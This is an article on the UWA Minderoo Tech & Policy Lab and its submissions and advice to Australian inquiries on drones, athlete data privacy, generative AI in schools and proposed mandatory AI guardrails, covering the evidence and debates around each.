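# The Minderoo Tech and Policy Lab's submissions to Australian inquiries on AI, privacy and online safety

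## The lab and its routes into Australian policy

The Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab is a research centre at the law school of the University of Western Australia (UWA) in Perth. It opened in 2020 and later became the UWA Tech & Policy Lab. Its researchers study how the law controls technology companies, or fails to. Almost from the start, they also tried to change that law by advising Australian governments and parliaments on privacy, artificial intelligence (AI) and online safety. Much of this advice took the form of submissions, which are written statements of evidence and recommendations that outsiders send to a government department, review or parliamentary committee that has asked for views.

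### Founders, funding and name

Julia Powles and Jacqueline Alderson founded and led the lab together. Powles is a lawyer who specialises in privacy, intellectual property and the law of AI. The University of Western Australia (UWA) hired her in 2019, after she had worked abroad for over ten years, most recently at New York University and Cornell Tech. Alderson works in biomechanics, the study of how the body moves. According to UWA's *Tackling worldwide challenges in digital technology* (2021), she had by then spent over twenty years applying motion capture, wearable devices and machine learning to sport and health. Her background helps explain why one of the first projects at a centre for technology law was about the data that professional sports collect on athletes.

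The University of Western Australia announced the lab on 14 August 2020. Minderoo Foundation, the Australian charity of the mining magnate Andrew Forrest, provided A$4.8 million in funding (University of Western Australia, *New tech and policy lab to tackle biggest challenges*, 2020). The Perth lab was part of a larger programme with companion centres at Cambridge, Oxford, New York University and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The Cambridge centre, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2022), calls the group the Tech Impact Network and says its aim is to "re-balance power in a networked world". The Perth lab led one of the programme's three themes, "tackling lawlessness".

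The lab began work in October 2020, according to its *About us* page, although the university's magazine gave September. The foundation's gifts covered 2020 and 2021. By late 2022 the centre was using the name UWA Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab, and by 2024 it had dropped "Minderoo". UWA recognised it as a University Strategic Research Centre in November 2023. By then it had also received other funding, including a share in a grant from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade for work with IT for Change, a think tank in Bangalore, from 2023 to 2025. The UWA Tech & Policy Lab now states that it and its researchers have "no ongoing affiliation" with the foundation.

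That statement matters to anyone searching government websites for the lab's views, because Minderoo Foundation also lodges submissions and campaigns on the same subjects. In late 2025 it set up a programme called SafeAI, and in May 2026 it brought AI experts to Parliament House in Canberra to meet the deputy prime minister and other ministers. It also commissions polling. In one survey of more than 2,000 people, reported in the foundation's *8 things to know about artificial intelligence*, 69 per cent chose strict AI rules over minimal ones when those were the only two options. None of this is the lab's work. A document with "Minderoo" on the cover may come from the foundation, the Cambridge centre or the Perth lab, and readers can tell which only from the signature page.

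It is less clear whether the lab still operates, as there was little sign of activity in 2026. Powles left in 2025 to run a technology law institute in Los Angeles, which UCLA School of Law's *Julia Powles joins the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy* (2025) announced on 27 May. Alderson has also gone to UCLA, and both founders appear in UCLA DataX's *People*, the staff list of the university's data science initiative. The University of Western Australia's *Research entities* still listed the lab in February 2026, but UWA does not appear to have named a new director or announced a closure. In August 2026, the University of Western Australia's *Project launch* (2026) publicised a project on legal guardrails for AI. The partners it named included UWA's Data Institute, Curtin University and Murdoch University, but not the lab.

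### What the lab meant by "lawlessness"

At the launch, Powles said that technology companies, compared with other industries and utilities, worked in a legal vacuum and felt little obligation to answer to national rules. She called this a "state of exception", a term from political theory for the suspension of ordinary law. The lab's website later made the same charge against Google, Facebook, Uber and Microsoft/OpenAI.

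The lab uses "lawlessness" to mean that no jurisdiction in the world has the laws, policies and institutions to govern the technology industry *effectively* and so protect people. The claim would be false if it meant that there were no laws at all, since Australia has had a Privacy Act since 1988 and had an online safety statute before the lab existed. But a country can have plenty of statutes and still fail the lab's test if they miss the conduct that does the damage or if nobody enforces them. The claim's weakness is that the lab offers no measure of effectiveness alongside it, so a sceptic cannot say what evidence would prove it wrong.

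Alderson, in the University of Western Australia's *Navigating the nexus of AI biomechanics and the law*, likened technology regulation to speed limits and to food and building safety. Customers aren't expected to inspect a kitchen or a building's foundations themselves, because these have to meet a common standard. She complained that users of new technology have to judge the risks alone. On this view, regulation is compatible with invention, and the lab told the government in two submissions that insisting on principled innovation saves innovation rather than stopping it.

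### Who writes the rules

A government that accepts some of this complaint must still decide who will write the new rules and who will enforce them. Australia uses three arrangements for this.

Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules, and breaking them carries no legal penalty. The Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation is an example. DIGI, an association of technology companies, published it in February 2021. Each company chooses whether to sign.

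The Online Safety Act 2021 uses co-regulation for several kinds of harmful material. Under this system, industry bodies draft codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, who administers the Act, decides whether they are good enough to register and can enforce them once registered. If they are not good enough, the commissioner can write a mandatory standard instead. In The Policymaker, Rys Farthing and Judith Bessant warned that draft codes from technology companies could put Australian children at risk, and they wanted government to lead the work.

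Binding regulation means duties that a law or a regulator sets, with penalties for breach. The Privacy Act 1988 is the obvious Australian example. The Attorney-General's Department's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025) describes it as governing how federal agencies and "certain private sector and not-for-profit organisations" handle personal information. Many businesses are not covered, because the Act has long exempted most of those with a turnover of A$3 million or less.

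The lab had doubts about co-regulation from early on. When the government published a draft of the Online Safety Act, the Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab's *Submission on the Bill for a New Online Safety Act* addressed whether industry should design industry codes at all and whether earlier codes had worked. A few months later, UWA's magazine described the lab as offering democratic alternatives to "unworkable proposals" that would make Facebook and Twitter police abuse on their own platforms.

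### Three routes for formal advice

Someone outside government can put such a view to an Australian government on the record in three main ways, which differ mostly in what the recipient must do afterwards.

The most common route is the departmental consultation, in which a department publishes a discussion paper or a draft bill and invites comment. The Australian Department of Infrastructure took submissions on the draft online safety law until 14 February 2021 and told contributors only that it would use them to inform changes to the draft. No general law obliges a department to reply to a submission or to explain why it set one aside. The review of the Privacy Act that began in October 2020 was a larger consultation of this kind. The Attorney-General's Department conducted the review itself, invited submissions and met interested groups. Under the review's terms, the public would see the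 report only after the government had considered it.

A statutory review is one that an Act of Parliament requires, usually after a fixed number of years. The minister arranges the review and the Act normally requires the minister to table the report in parliament, so the findings become public whether or not the government likes them. The recent review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act, a law on sharing government-held data, had two rounds. The Attorney-General's Department and others made submissions in mid-2025. The reviewer then published draft findings for comment. In *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2026), the University of Melbourne responded to selected draft recommendations and asked that the Act explicitly encourage research. A second round is useful because contributors can see how the reviewer treated their advice while there is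 still time to argue. Powles and Sim wrote the lab's submission to another statutory review, that of the Online Safety Act, in 2024.

Submissions to a parliamentary inquiry go to a committee of House of Representatives members, senators, or both. The committee decides which submissions to accept and publish, calls witnesses to public hearings, and reports to parliament. The government should then respond within six months to a House committee and within three to a Senate one, though governments often miss these deadlines. Party politics also matters more here. The bill that became the data-sharing law went to a Senate committee with a government majority, which proposed three minor changes, while the Labor opposition wanted the bill scrapped. According to iTnews' *Senate committee urges further privacy guidance in data sharing laws*, the committee dealt with some of the privacy and security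 concerns that contributors had raised but avoided other crucial ones.

The people who receive the lab's work through these routes don't have to adopt any of it, so a citation is weak evidence of influence. A footnote in a committee's report shows that somebody read the submission. To show that the submission changed the decision, one has to rule out two ordinary explanations: that the officials had already made up their minds, and that many other contributors made the same point.

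### The drone consultation

The Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab first encountered this problem in 2020, when the infrastructure department published an issues paper on a national drone policy. The lab responded with its *Submission to National Aviation Policy Issues Paper on Emerging Aviation Technologies*, which the research fellow Tomas Fitzgerald led. The lab objected that the department's plan put the needs of industry first and treated the public as an afterthought. It made seven recommendations. One was to ban commercial and recreational drones by default unless the local community permitted them. Another was to replace the goal of a "nationally consistent" policy with a "nationally co-ordinated" one, which would leave local governments free to set their own rules on noise and privacy. The lab also criticised a principle under which the government would "encourage" best practice, because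 this implied that poor practice was tolerable outside safety and security. It proposed "facilitate" instead, although that word does not by itself create an obligation either.

The consultation process also drew criticism. In an earlier review of drone noise, a quarter of the 92 responses were confidential, so residents could not read or answer them. Confidential responses also make it harder to work out later whose advice the department followed.

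In August 2021 the University of Western Australia wrote that the lab had "successfully motivated a wholesale pivot" in drone policy, away from promoting the industry and towards a federal role in coordinating national, state and local rules. The policy does resemble the lab's recommendation on coordination. But the university was describing its own centre's success, and the government had presented the policy quite differently three months earlier. *Australia Leading the Digital Revolution in Aviation* (2021), a press release by the responsible minister, Michael McCormack, is about new jobs and Australia's place as a world leader.

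The best evidence against the pivot is the UWA Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab's *Response to the Infrastructure Planning Guidelines for Drone Delivery Services*, which addressed draft guidelines the department released in November 2022. In it, Nardine Alnemr, Anna Zenz and Hannah Smith wrote that the department had spent 14 months talking to industry without meaningfully engaging citizens. They added that the draft did not follow earlier recommendations, including the lab's, to put community consultation at the centre. By their count, only one of the 60 submissions to the 2020 consultation had come from a local residents' group. The lab may have helped win some coordination between levels of government, since the department consulted the states and territories on the guidelines. But two years after the 2020 consultation, the lab was still making its main demand, that communities should decide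 whether to have delivery drones at all.

### Powles's seats on advisory bodies

Between 2022 and 2025, Powles also reached policymakers by sitting on several advisory bodies that governments and parliament set up. Her University of Western Australia staff profile, *Julia Powles*, lists the dates and who chose her.

| Body | Dates | Who appointed Powles |
|---|---|---|
| National Robotics Strategy Advisory Committee (federal) | 2022–24 | Ed Husic, the industry and science minister |
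| Think Tank on Responsible AI (federal) | 2022–24 | National AI Centre |
| Expert advisory panel, House inquiry into generative AI in education | 2023–24 | Lisa Chesters, the committee's chair |
| Privacy and Responsible Information Sharing Implementation Steering Committee (Western Australia) | 2023–25 | Head of the Department of the Premier and Cabinet |
| Copyright and AI Reference Group (federal) | 2024–25 | Commercial and Copyright Law Branch, Attorney-General's Department |

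Powles had also served on a Western Australian working group on data sharing in 2019, before the lab existed. The education panel is unusual because she gave evidence on AI in schools to the same inquiry she was advising.

Unlike a submission, a seat like this lets a member see proposals early, object while the text is still easy to change, and hear why officials resist an idea. The appointment also shows that someone in government wanted Powles's opinion, but it doesn't show that they followed it.

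The public mainly sees the start and end of a committee's work. Governments announce the members, as Husic did for the robotics committee in a statement that Australian Manufacturing reported, and may later publish a strategy or pass a law. The discussion in between mostly stays private. The federal government released its National Robotics Strategy in May 2024, but readers cannot tell from it which passages Powles argued for, which were included despite her objections, or whether she persuaded the committee to drop a bad idea.

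Powles was a member of the Western Australian committee when the state passed its Privacy and Responsible Information Sharing Act in 2024. But the committee's title refers to implementation, and membership alone does not show that she shaped what the law requires.

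## Athlete data and privacy law, 2020 to 2026

The lab's work on privacy law began with professional sport. In *Getting Ahead of the Game*, Powles, Walsh and colleagues (2022) argued that Australian professional sports collect more personal information about athletes than they can meaningfully deal with. The lab produced this discussion paper with the Australian Academy of Science, with support from Minderoo Foundation, and released it on 13 April 2022. The Academy commissioned the paper and it was not a submission to an inquiry, so no department or committee had to consider it or reply to it.

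### How the paper reached its findings

Powles chaired the project with Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence. Their twelve-member working group included Alderson, sports scientists and doctors, lawyers, social scientists and former athletes. In their 2022 article for The Conversation, *Has the monitoring of professional athletes' intimate information gone too far?*, Powles and Walsh said that the work took 18 months and included interviews with 25 practitioners from professional sport in Australia, the United States and Europe. The Australian Academy of Science's *Professional sport ecosystem questionnaire* asked what data sports collect on athletes, what they use it for and how they obtain consent. Practitioners know what data a club records, but they are a less reliable source on whether players feel able to refuse.

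The Australian Academy of Science's media release for the launch, *Professional athletes subjected to unjustified collection of personal data* (2022), lists what sports collect: sensor and video data on athletes' bodies in training and matches, and records of their mental health, sleep, food intake and menstruation. Cloud providers, device makers, analytics firms and athlete management systems handle some of this information. Powles and Walsh found that sports scientists could rarely say where it went, and governing bodies and athletes even more rarely.

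The group called the collection excessive partly because so much of the data is a poor guide to what clubs want to know. A club trying to predict soft-tissue injuries can record a player's running distance, duration and number of sprints, and may test for differences in muscle strength. These figures show roughly how hard the muscles worked, but not what causes an injury, and Powles and Walsh wrote that no amount of machine learning could bridge that gap. Alderson, who led the scientific review, was more measured in the University of Western Australia's *Has data collection from professional athletes gone too far?* She said trackers give insight into overall movement and effort but were "still some distance" from robust injury prevention. Her view implies that better evidence could one day justify more collection.

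The group also objected on legal grounds. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation may collect personal information only where it is "reasonably necessary" for the organisation's functions or activities. The Australian Academy of Science's summary of the paper cites guidance from the federal privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), that information which is "merely helpful, desirable or convenient" does not meet this test. Information that an organisation stores in case it needs it later also fails. Powles and Walsh described professional sport as storing information in this way, which, if accurate, meant that many clubs were already breaking the law.

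They also objected to the label "performance data", which is common in sport but has no meaning in Australian law. They argued that most of this data is health information, which the Act protects more strictly. Sports Lawyer, a law firm that read the paper, was a little more cautious. In *Athlete Data Privacy and Performance* (2022), it saw "a strong argument" for treating much of this data as health information, but warned that it may not always receive the same protection as, say, an injury record.

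In the media release, Powles called athlete data collection "almost completely unregulated", but the paper's argument relies on existing rules. Her complaint makes more sense as the lab's usual charge of lawlessness, by which it means that those rules have little effect.

### The limits it proposed

The paper called for legal, organisational and ethical limits on athlete data, but its summary is general, mainly urging guardrails, better governance and a national conversation. Anderson's hostile response, *We're Putting Athlete Data in the Hands of Athletes. Why Aren't You?*, quotes the paper as reporting a more concrete recommendation from bioethicists for an independent regulatory body of data scientists, player associations, regulatory experts and sports administrators.

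A year later the lab was more specific. Powles and Alderson (2023), in *Best Practice Principles on Athlete-Centric Governance of Technology and Athlete Information*, wrote a four-page guide in collaboration with the Australian Institute of Sport (AIS), the national agency for elite sport. The guide has three principles:

- **Justify each decision.** An organisation should state a purpose more specific than improving performance, give the scientific evidence that connects the data to that purpose, and explain why the data is reasonably necessary.
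- **Put the athlete's interests before the organisation's.** Athletes should be able to see their information, challenge decisions that rely on it, and withdraw consent at any time.
- **Settle common questions centrally.** Otherwise each athlete faces an endless run of disclosures and consent forms.

The AIS recommends that national sporting organisations adopt the guide, which creates no penalty for those that don't.

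Powles and Walsh also claimed that their work had already inspired "key players in the sector". One example they gave was an AIS programme that had restrained the tracking of menstrual cycles. But the 2023 guide dates the AIS advice on menstrual tracking to 2020, when the working group was only getting started. Their other example is easier to credit. The Rugby League Players Association had begun working with researchers on a small test of whether players' intimate information is linked to health outcomes.

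### From a tracker to a contract

Location data that a club gathers for a player's benefit can end up hurting that player. A footballer wears a GPS unit that records position, speed and acceleration. Staff use the readings to calculate total distance and workload, then decide how hard the player should train. A National Rugby League employee explains in Catapult's *The importance of centralised data & multi-team partnerships*, on a vendor's website, that the league receives each club's match summaries and the underlying readings, taken ten times a second.

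Clubs use athlete data to manage workload and study the game, but they can also use it to decide who plays. *AFL players call for data protection overhaul* (Snape, May 2024) reported Powles's finding that Australian Football League (AFL) clubs cite such data as the reason for benching a player or changing a training programme, although the data omits context. For instance, a player might cover less ground because the coach gave them a different role. Paul Marsh, who ran the players' union, told Snape that performance data could directly affect a player's next contract.

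The data can also leave the club. In *Protecting athletes and their data are two sides of the same coin*, Smith describes meeting club staff who still had years of data on athletes at their former club, which they were about to play. Smith also reports that someone at an American university exposed an athlete's health information to a league, which affected the salary it offered. Both accounts are anecdotes, and Smith heads Kitman Labs, a company that sells data systems to sports teams. A leak at Port Adelaide, an AFL club, is better documented. The club reported a breach in November 2023, and players' personal information was still circulating online the next year, though the club said none of it posed a serious risk of misuse.

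The Privacy Act generally allows an organisation to use personal information only for the purpose for which it collected it, or in other ways the person would expect or has agreed to, as the law firm Holding Redlich explains in *Data protection in sport* (2022). A club that collects running data to prevent injuries needs a further basis for using it in a salary negotiation. Clubs commonly look for that basis in the player's contract, but the firm, citing the athlete paper, warned that a general clause is not enough.

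### Whether a player can refuse

The Act normally requires consent before an organisation collects sensitive information, including health information. Holding Redlich adds that the consent must be voluntary, specific and informed, and that the athlete must be able to withdraw it. According to the athlete paper, however, professional sport is a workplace, and the power clubs and leagues hold over players makes free agreement doubtful. In *The data of sport*, a column on the launch, Grossman (2022) wrote that few athletes who have spent years reaching the top will argue when a coach hands them a sensor and says it will help.

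The AFL's collective agreement offers some support for doubting that athletes consent freely. According to Sports Lawyer, the version in force in 2022 had players direct the club doctor to give their football-related medical records to both club and league. A player who agreed to show a medical history to one club interested in a trade also had to show it to any other interested club. Players formally consent to these terms but have little room to vary them. Lewis Silkin's *Wearable technology in elite sport* (2026), on British law, also questions whether athletes can freely give explicit consent to their clubs. It adds that wearables collect so much data, so continuously, that consent may not be fully informed either.

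*Information Flows for Athletes' Health and Performance Data* (2024) found that athletes can generally refuse data collection but often don't, because of team norms. *GPS tracking is everywhere in pro sports* found that many players in the women's AFL competition were uncomfortable with at least some of their clubs' monitoring. *I lied a little bit*, a study based on interviews with 13 elite Australian athletes, found that they saw reporting their own data as a burden. Its title suggests that some responded by giving false answers, which would make the data less useful to their clubs.

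Players can refuse, so "cannot refuse" is too strong. They also have a union to bargain for them, unlike most people under surveillance at work. But Powles told Snape that the AFL's data deals did not involve player representatives, and a right to refuse is a poor safeguard if using it damages a player's standing in the team. The paper's legal case doesn't depend on how freely players can refuse. The "reasonably necessary" test applies whether or not the player agrees, so a club cannot justify pointless collection by getting the player's consent.

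### Why clubs and leagues want the data

Clubs have good reasons to collect health data. They use it to treat players, and a club that unknowingly trades for an injured player may pay someone who cannot play. Sports Lawyer notes that the AFL also uses injury information to judge whether the game's rules need to change to protect players. A league needs data from every club for that purpose, and the league employee on Catapult's site says the data is more valid when all teams share it. The best example of a benefit to players comes from Grossman, who writes that data analysis helped prove the danger of concussion in American football.

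Much of this is compatible with the paper. At the launch, Powles said that aggregate counts such as metres run were what mattered, and that much of the other data went unused. She was also worried about money, because most sports have little of it and she thought they would do better to spend it on healthier environments and support for athletes, which are known to work. Her argument is persuasive about sleep scores that nobody reads. It is less persuasive about medical records in a player trade, where the data is useful to the club and the problem is that the club's interests differ from the player's.

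Anderson, a former National Football League player, attacked the paper from the other side. He wanted athletes to own their data and receive all of it as often as their teams do, and he saw new regulation as another way of controlling athletes. He had a commercial interest, since his company, BreakAway, supplies athletes with their data through an app. Access would help a player dispute a club's figures, and the lab's 2023 guide recommends it, but the club would still have its own copy during contract negotiations. Smith accepted that the field was a "wild west" but blamed bad software and wanted private companies to lead in fixing it. Secure software might have prevented the leaks he describes, but it does not stop clubs from collecting data without good reason.

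### The Privacy Act review

While the working group was writing, the federal government was reviewing the Privacy Act. The review grew out of the competition regulator's inquiry into digital platforms, and the Attorney-General's Department had to examine whether the Act's scope and enforcement were still fit for purpose. The department published an issues paper in October 2020 and a discussion paper in October 2021. Reset Tech Australia's *Response to Privacy Act Review Report* gives 16 February 2023 as the final report's release date. A web search found no submission from the lab or its directors to any stage of the review, but they may have made one.

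In November 2024 Parliament passed a first set of changes, the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act. It created a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, provided for a children's online privacy code, and required organisations to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. It deferred the harder questions about consent and exemptions. In August 2026 the government proposed a second set of changes. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney welcomed the proposal but called the reform "far from complete".

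### What the law does for athletes in late 2026

The 2026 proposal addresses the consent problem that the athlete paper described. It would require organisations to act "fairly and reasonably" when they collect or use personal information, even if the person has agreed. Edward Santow, who co-directs the UTS institute, said this would end the fiction that a ticked box lets an organisation do almost anything. The institute also cited an OAIC finding that 68 per cent of Australians feel they have no genuine choice about handing over their information. For athletes, the duty would shift the question from whether a player signed to whether the club acted fairly and reasonably. For now, athletes have weaker protections, such as guidance from the Australian Sports Commission, a federal agency, that consent for AI systems in sport should be ongoing and that participants must be able to withdraw it.

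Health data already had strong protection on paper before the review began, but it is unclear which tracker readings count as health information. A heart rate more clearly qualifies than a running distance. Since June 2025, players have been able to sue over invasions of privacy without relying on the regulator, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless. This right would probably not help a player whose club accidentally emailed medical records to the wrong person.

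Employee records are the largest gap. Gilbert + Tobin's *Privacy law reform series* explains that the Act lets private employers avoid its privacy principles for much of the information they hold about their staff. The 2021 discussion paper listed this exemption for possible reform. In *Lee v Superior Wood* (2019), which involved a sawmill worker who had refused to give his fingerprints, the Fair Work Commission held that the exemption covers records an employer already has but not the collection of new ones. On that reading, a club that employs its players needs their consent to collect sensitive data, but may not be bound by the Act when it later uses the data to manage them. Powles and Marsh saw careers at risk at this later stage. The UTS institute criticised the 2026 proposal for leaving the employer exemption in place, so the new duty of fairness might not cover the decisions that matter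 most to a player.

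## Generative AI in schools and the debate on binding AI rules, 2023 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some Australian education authorities banned it from schools, while individual schools built it into lessons. In May 2023 the education minister, Jason Clare, asked a House of Representatives committee to examine generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request). Powles, as the lab's director, gave the committee oral evidence on whether the technology could do what its promoters promised, and later on whether the government's guidance to schools was good enough.

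### Powles's evidence to the schools inquiry

Powles was on the four-member expert panel that advised the inquiry. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* to the committee's 2024 report, *Study Buddy or Influencer*, describes the panel as a sounding board that helped shape the collection of evidence. The panel's meetings opened and closed the public hearings, so Powles spoke before most witnesses and again after them. The Department of the House of Representatives' *Experts to discuss AI in Australian education* (2023) lists only one hour for all four experts at the first meeting, on 6 September 2023.

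According to Information Age, Powles told that hearing that generative AI tools "use computational techniques but have no notion of truth" and "don't know what they're generating". A language model learns patterns from a vast quantity of text and uses them to predict what should come next, so it can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. The University of Melbourne similarly told the committee that a model has no store of knowledge, only scores that rank possible continuations.

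Generative AI's mistakes are a bigger problem in a classroom than in most offices, because students often cannot yet spot them and teachers may not be able to either. James Curran, a panel member who ran the technology education provider Grok Academy, described a workshop at which someone gave ChatGPT an item from the digital technologies curriculum and asked for a matching lesson. The activity it produced had nothing to do with the item, and Curran thought most teachers would not have the expertise to notice.

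Powles also criticised personalised learning, the promise that software will adapt to each student. She called the idea of "all-singing, all-dancing, magical, personalised learning assistants" a lie, and warned that the tools could lead students onto tangents far from sound teaching and distract schools from what researchers already know about education. She had made a similar argument about athlete trackers a year earlier.

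Both claims are about the chatbots of 2023. Models have since become much more accurate, so "no notion of truth" is now a poor guide to how often they fail. But the claim about personalised learning needs separate evidence, because a tutor can give correct answers and still teach badly.

### Whether the tools help students learn

Leslie Loble, a panel member from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), was more hopeful. Loble told the hearing that intelligent tutoring systems showed "tremendous promise" because they adjust to each student's level. But these systems are older than ChatGPT and usually cover a defined subject, so evidence that they work does not show that a general chatbot will. Loble recognised the difference, saying that "more structured AI" could have positive effects when it followed what was known to work in education, and warned the committee not to be seduced by the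 technology. Loble and Powles therefore disagreed less than their language suggests.

Other witnesses made a stronger case for the new tools. In *Opportunities as educational tool*, a chapter of the same Parliament of Australia report, Ian Reid of the Australian Academy of Science suggested that personalised tutoring could help where teachers are scarce, such as in regional high schools whose students have very different abilities. Anthony England, of the private school Pymble Ladies' College, said the tools were less dangerous than people believed. According to iTnews' *Sydney educator says GenAI will change what schools assess*, England wanted people to see generative AI as a "making tool" instead of an "answer machine". His view is a reasonable reply to Powles's point about truth, because a false statement in a draft does less harm if the student questions and rewrites it.

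These witnesses had little evidence about learning. In a survey by an association of independent school heads, 43 per cent of respondents had seen gains in engagement, learning or both, while a slim majority thought it was too early to tell. South Australia's education department called its trial of a school chatbot, EdChat, a success because the filters worked and students and teachers found it useful. Neither result shows that students learned more than they would have without the tools.

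The committee came close to Powles's view of the evidence, writing in the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts on teachers and education system* that there was "no compelling evidence" that generative AI tools would provide any advantage to learning. It cited UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, for its wider doubts about educational technology. When it discussed personalised learning, it called the technology "a unique opportunity" and did not mention Powles's objection.

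The committee recommended putting education-specific AI tools into the curriculum, including "study buddies" that quiz students and explain ideas. It also wanted the government to evaluate pilot programs and fund research into good and bad effects. But the committee asked for national adoption before the results were in. Some classrooms have to use a tool before anyone can measure its effects there, but a trial needs only a limited number of schools.

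Two trials published in 2025 give a better idea of how the tools affect learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran one with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints, or with no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. The hints largely removed this harm, and students who had them also did far better in practice, but they did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

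The other trial, by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, compared an AI tutor with well-taught physics classes at Harvard. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But the instructors had supplied the tutor with worked solutions and designed it around established teaching methods. The students were also unusually able, and the trial covered only two lessons.

The Harvard result is hard to reconcile with Powles's claim that personalised assistants are a lie. The Turkish result supports her narrower warning that a general chatbot can leave students worse off. Both trials used GPT-4, a model from 2023, so they are weaker evidence about current systems. Schools also have limited control over which tools students use. Students can use generative AI outside school whether or not their teachers approve, according to the OECD's *Exploring effective uses of generative artificial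 intelligence in education* (2026). A school may buy a carefully designed AI tutor and still have students who get their answers from an ordinary chatbot at home.

### Guidance for schools or enforceable rules

In December 2023 Australia's governments released a national framework for generative AI in schools. It has 25 guiding statements under six principles, including fairness, transparency and privacy, and state governments and non-government school authorities decide how to apply it. When the expert panel met again on 20 March 2024, its members disagreed about the framework. Parliament of Australia's *Integration practices and policies* reports that Curran said it was helping schools have more principled conversations and that Loble called it a "fabulous first step". Powles said that it was not yet the "meaningful guiding framework" it needed to be. The committee quoted this remark but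 not her reasons.

Powles was happier with a ban on generative AI in peer review, the process in which researchers assess each other's work. She explained that a reviewer cannot paste a submission into a chatbot and ask for a simple version, because nobody can guarantee where the information will end up. She praised the national institutions behind the ban for taking "such a clear position". Reviewers can follow that rule without knowing how the chatbot works, whereas readers of the schools framework have to judge whether a product is fair, transparent and safe.

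Nicholas Davis, the panel's fourth member and co-director of the UTS Human Technology Institute, said that the average school was "very poorly placed" to buy these systems thoughtfully, and that Australia had no standards for whether educational technology worked. Loble worried that checking products would add to teachers' workload. The committee responded by recommending that technical staff take over the parts of the framework that teachers are not qualified to apply.

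In the Parliament of Australia's *Risks and responses*, the committee also recommended that the government regulate educational technology companies through a binding, risk-based legal framework and make safeguards compulsory for high-risk systems. The law would apply to overseas companies too, and would require companies to disclose how they trained their systems and on what data. The committee also asked the government to treat AI that detects students' emotions as an unacceptable risk, as the European Union does.

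These recommendations would have protected schools much more firmly than the framework, but there is little reason to credit Powles with them. The chapter on risks does not cite her, the committee drew openly on European law, and several other contributors, including the Centre for Digital Wellbeing and the university staff union, had asked for similar rules. The Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, preferred to clarify existing laws and warned that a model unique to Australia could discourage investment.

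The Australian Government (2026) replied to the committee in April 2026, about 20 months after the committee finished its report and long after the six-month deadline. The government supported one of the 25 recommendations, on school funding, and "noted" the other 24 without committing to act on them. It pointed instead to work already under way, such as a A$1.8 million project to set expectations for AI products in schools. Part of that project deals with how to measure whether a product helps students learn, evidence that Powles and the committee had found missing.

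The government was also contributing A$5 million to four pilots in Western Australia and New South Wales. The money came from a fund for reducing teachers' workload, so the pilots may show that chatbots save teachers time without showing whether students learn more.

### The 2023 consultation on AI rules

From 1 June to 4 August 2023, the federal industry department also consulted on AI across the whole economy, through a discussion paper called *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. It received more than 500 submissions. A web search found none from the lab, although the department may have received one.

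The paper proposed regulating AI according to risk, so that a system for deciding university admissions would face stricter rules than a spelling checker. It then asked whether those rules should be voluntary or legally binding for companies.

Reset.Tech Australia, a policy group that works on digital threats to democracy, recommended avoiding both voluntary and co-regulatory models in its *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023). Rejecting co-regulation was the more ambitious recommendation, because registered codes are enforceable, unlike voluntary ones. Critics of registered codes object that companies write the first draft, which lets them decide what the regulator will be arguing about. Farthing and Bessant had raised much the same concern about the online safety codes for children.

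The UTS Human Technology Institute wanted a mix of hard law, which regulators and courts can enforce, and soft law, such as technical standards and guidance. Its *HTI Submission to the DISR Discussion Paper* welcomed the government's premise that good regulation builds public trust and so helps the country benefit from AI. With soft law, a standards body can describe how to test a system in more detail than parliament would, and can update the test without a new Act. But a company can ignore a standard without penalty unless a law requires compliance.

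Both groups accepted that some AI rules had to be compulsory, but they disagreed about whether industry could be trusted with any of the rest. The answer depends partly on enforcement, because a poorly funded regulator may have to accept a weak code rather than reject it and write a better one.

The government's reply in January 2024, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, was closer to the institute's position. The government said it would consider mandatory guardrails while working with industry on a voluntary safety standard and voluntary labels for AI-generated material. It reported that contributors broadly agreed voluntary guardrails were not enough, but it wanted low-risk AI to develop largely unimpeded. The voluntary measures could start at once, but mandatory guardrails still needed a definition of "high-risk", further consultation and an Act of Parliament.

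### What happened to the mandatory guardrails

In September 2024 the industry department published a proposal for ten mandatory guardrails. Organisations that developed or deployed high-risk AI would have to manage its risks, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. They would also have to keep records, make sure people could oversee the system, tell users when they were dealing with AI, and let people affected by the system challenge the outcome. The most capable general-purpose models would count as high-risk whatever their intended use, because their developers cannot foresee every use.

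The proposal left open how to make these duties law. Parliament could amend existing statutes one by one, pass a framework law that other statutes would draw on, or pass a single AI Act with its own regulator. The first option would use regulators who already knew their industries, but could leave gaps between them. A single Act would be more consistent, at the risk of duplicating rules that businesses already had to follow. On the same day, the department released a voluntary standard with almost the same ten guardrails, so companies could see what the law might require.

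A Senate committee on adopting AI was examining the same subject in the main parliamentary inquiry into AI regulation. It reported in November 2024 and recommended a dedicated, economy-wide law for high-risk uses. The committee's list of 245 submissions does not name the lab, though individual researchers could have made submissions in their own names.

Support for the guardrails then weakened inside government. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, proposed pausing them until regulators had checked existing law for gaps. It argued that most harms from AI were already illegal in some form, and that new duties could slow useful investment. This argument is strongest for familiar wrongs, such as a company misleading its customers through a chatbot. It is weaker for systems whose faults are hard for an injured person to detect or prove, because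 most existing laws apply only after the harm. The government had itself said in its interim response of January 2024 that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI before it occurred.

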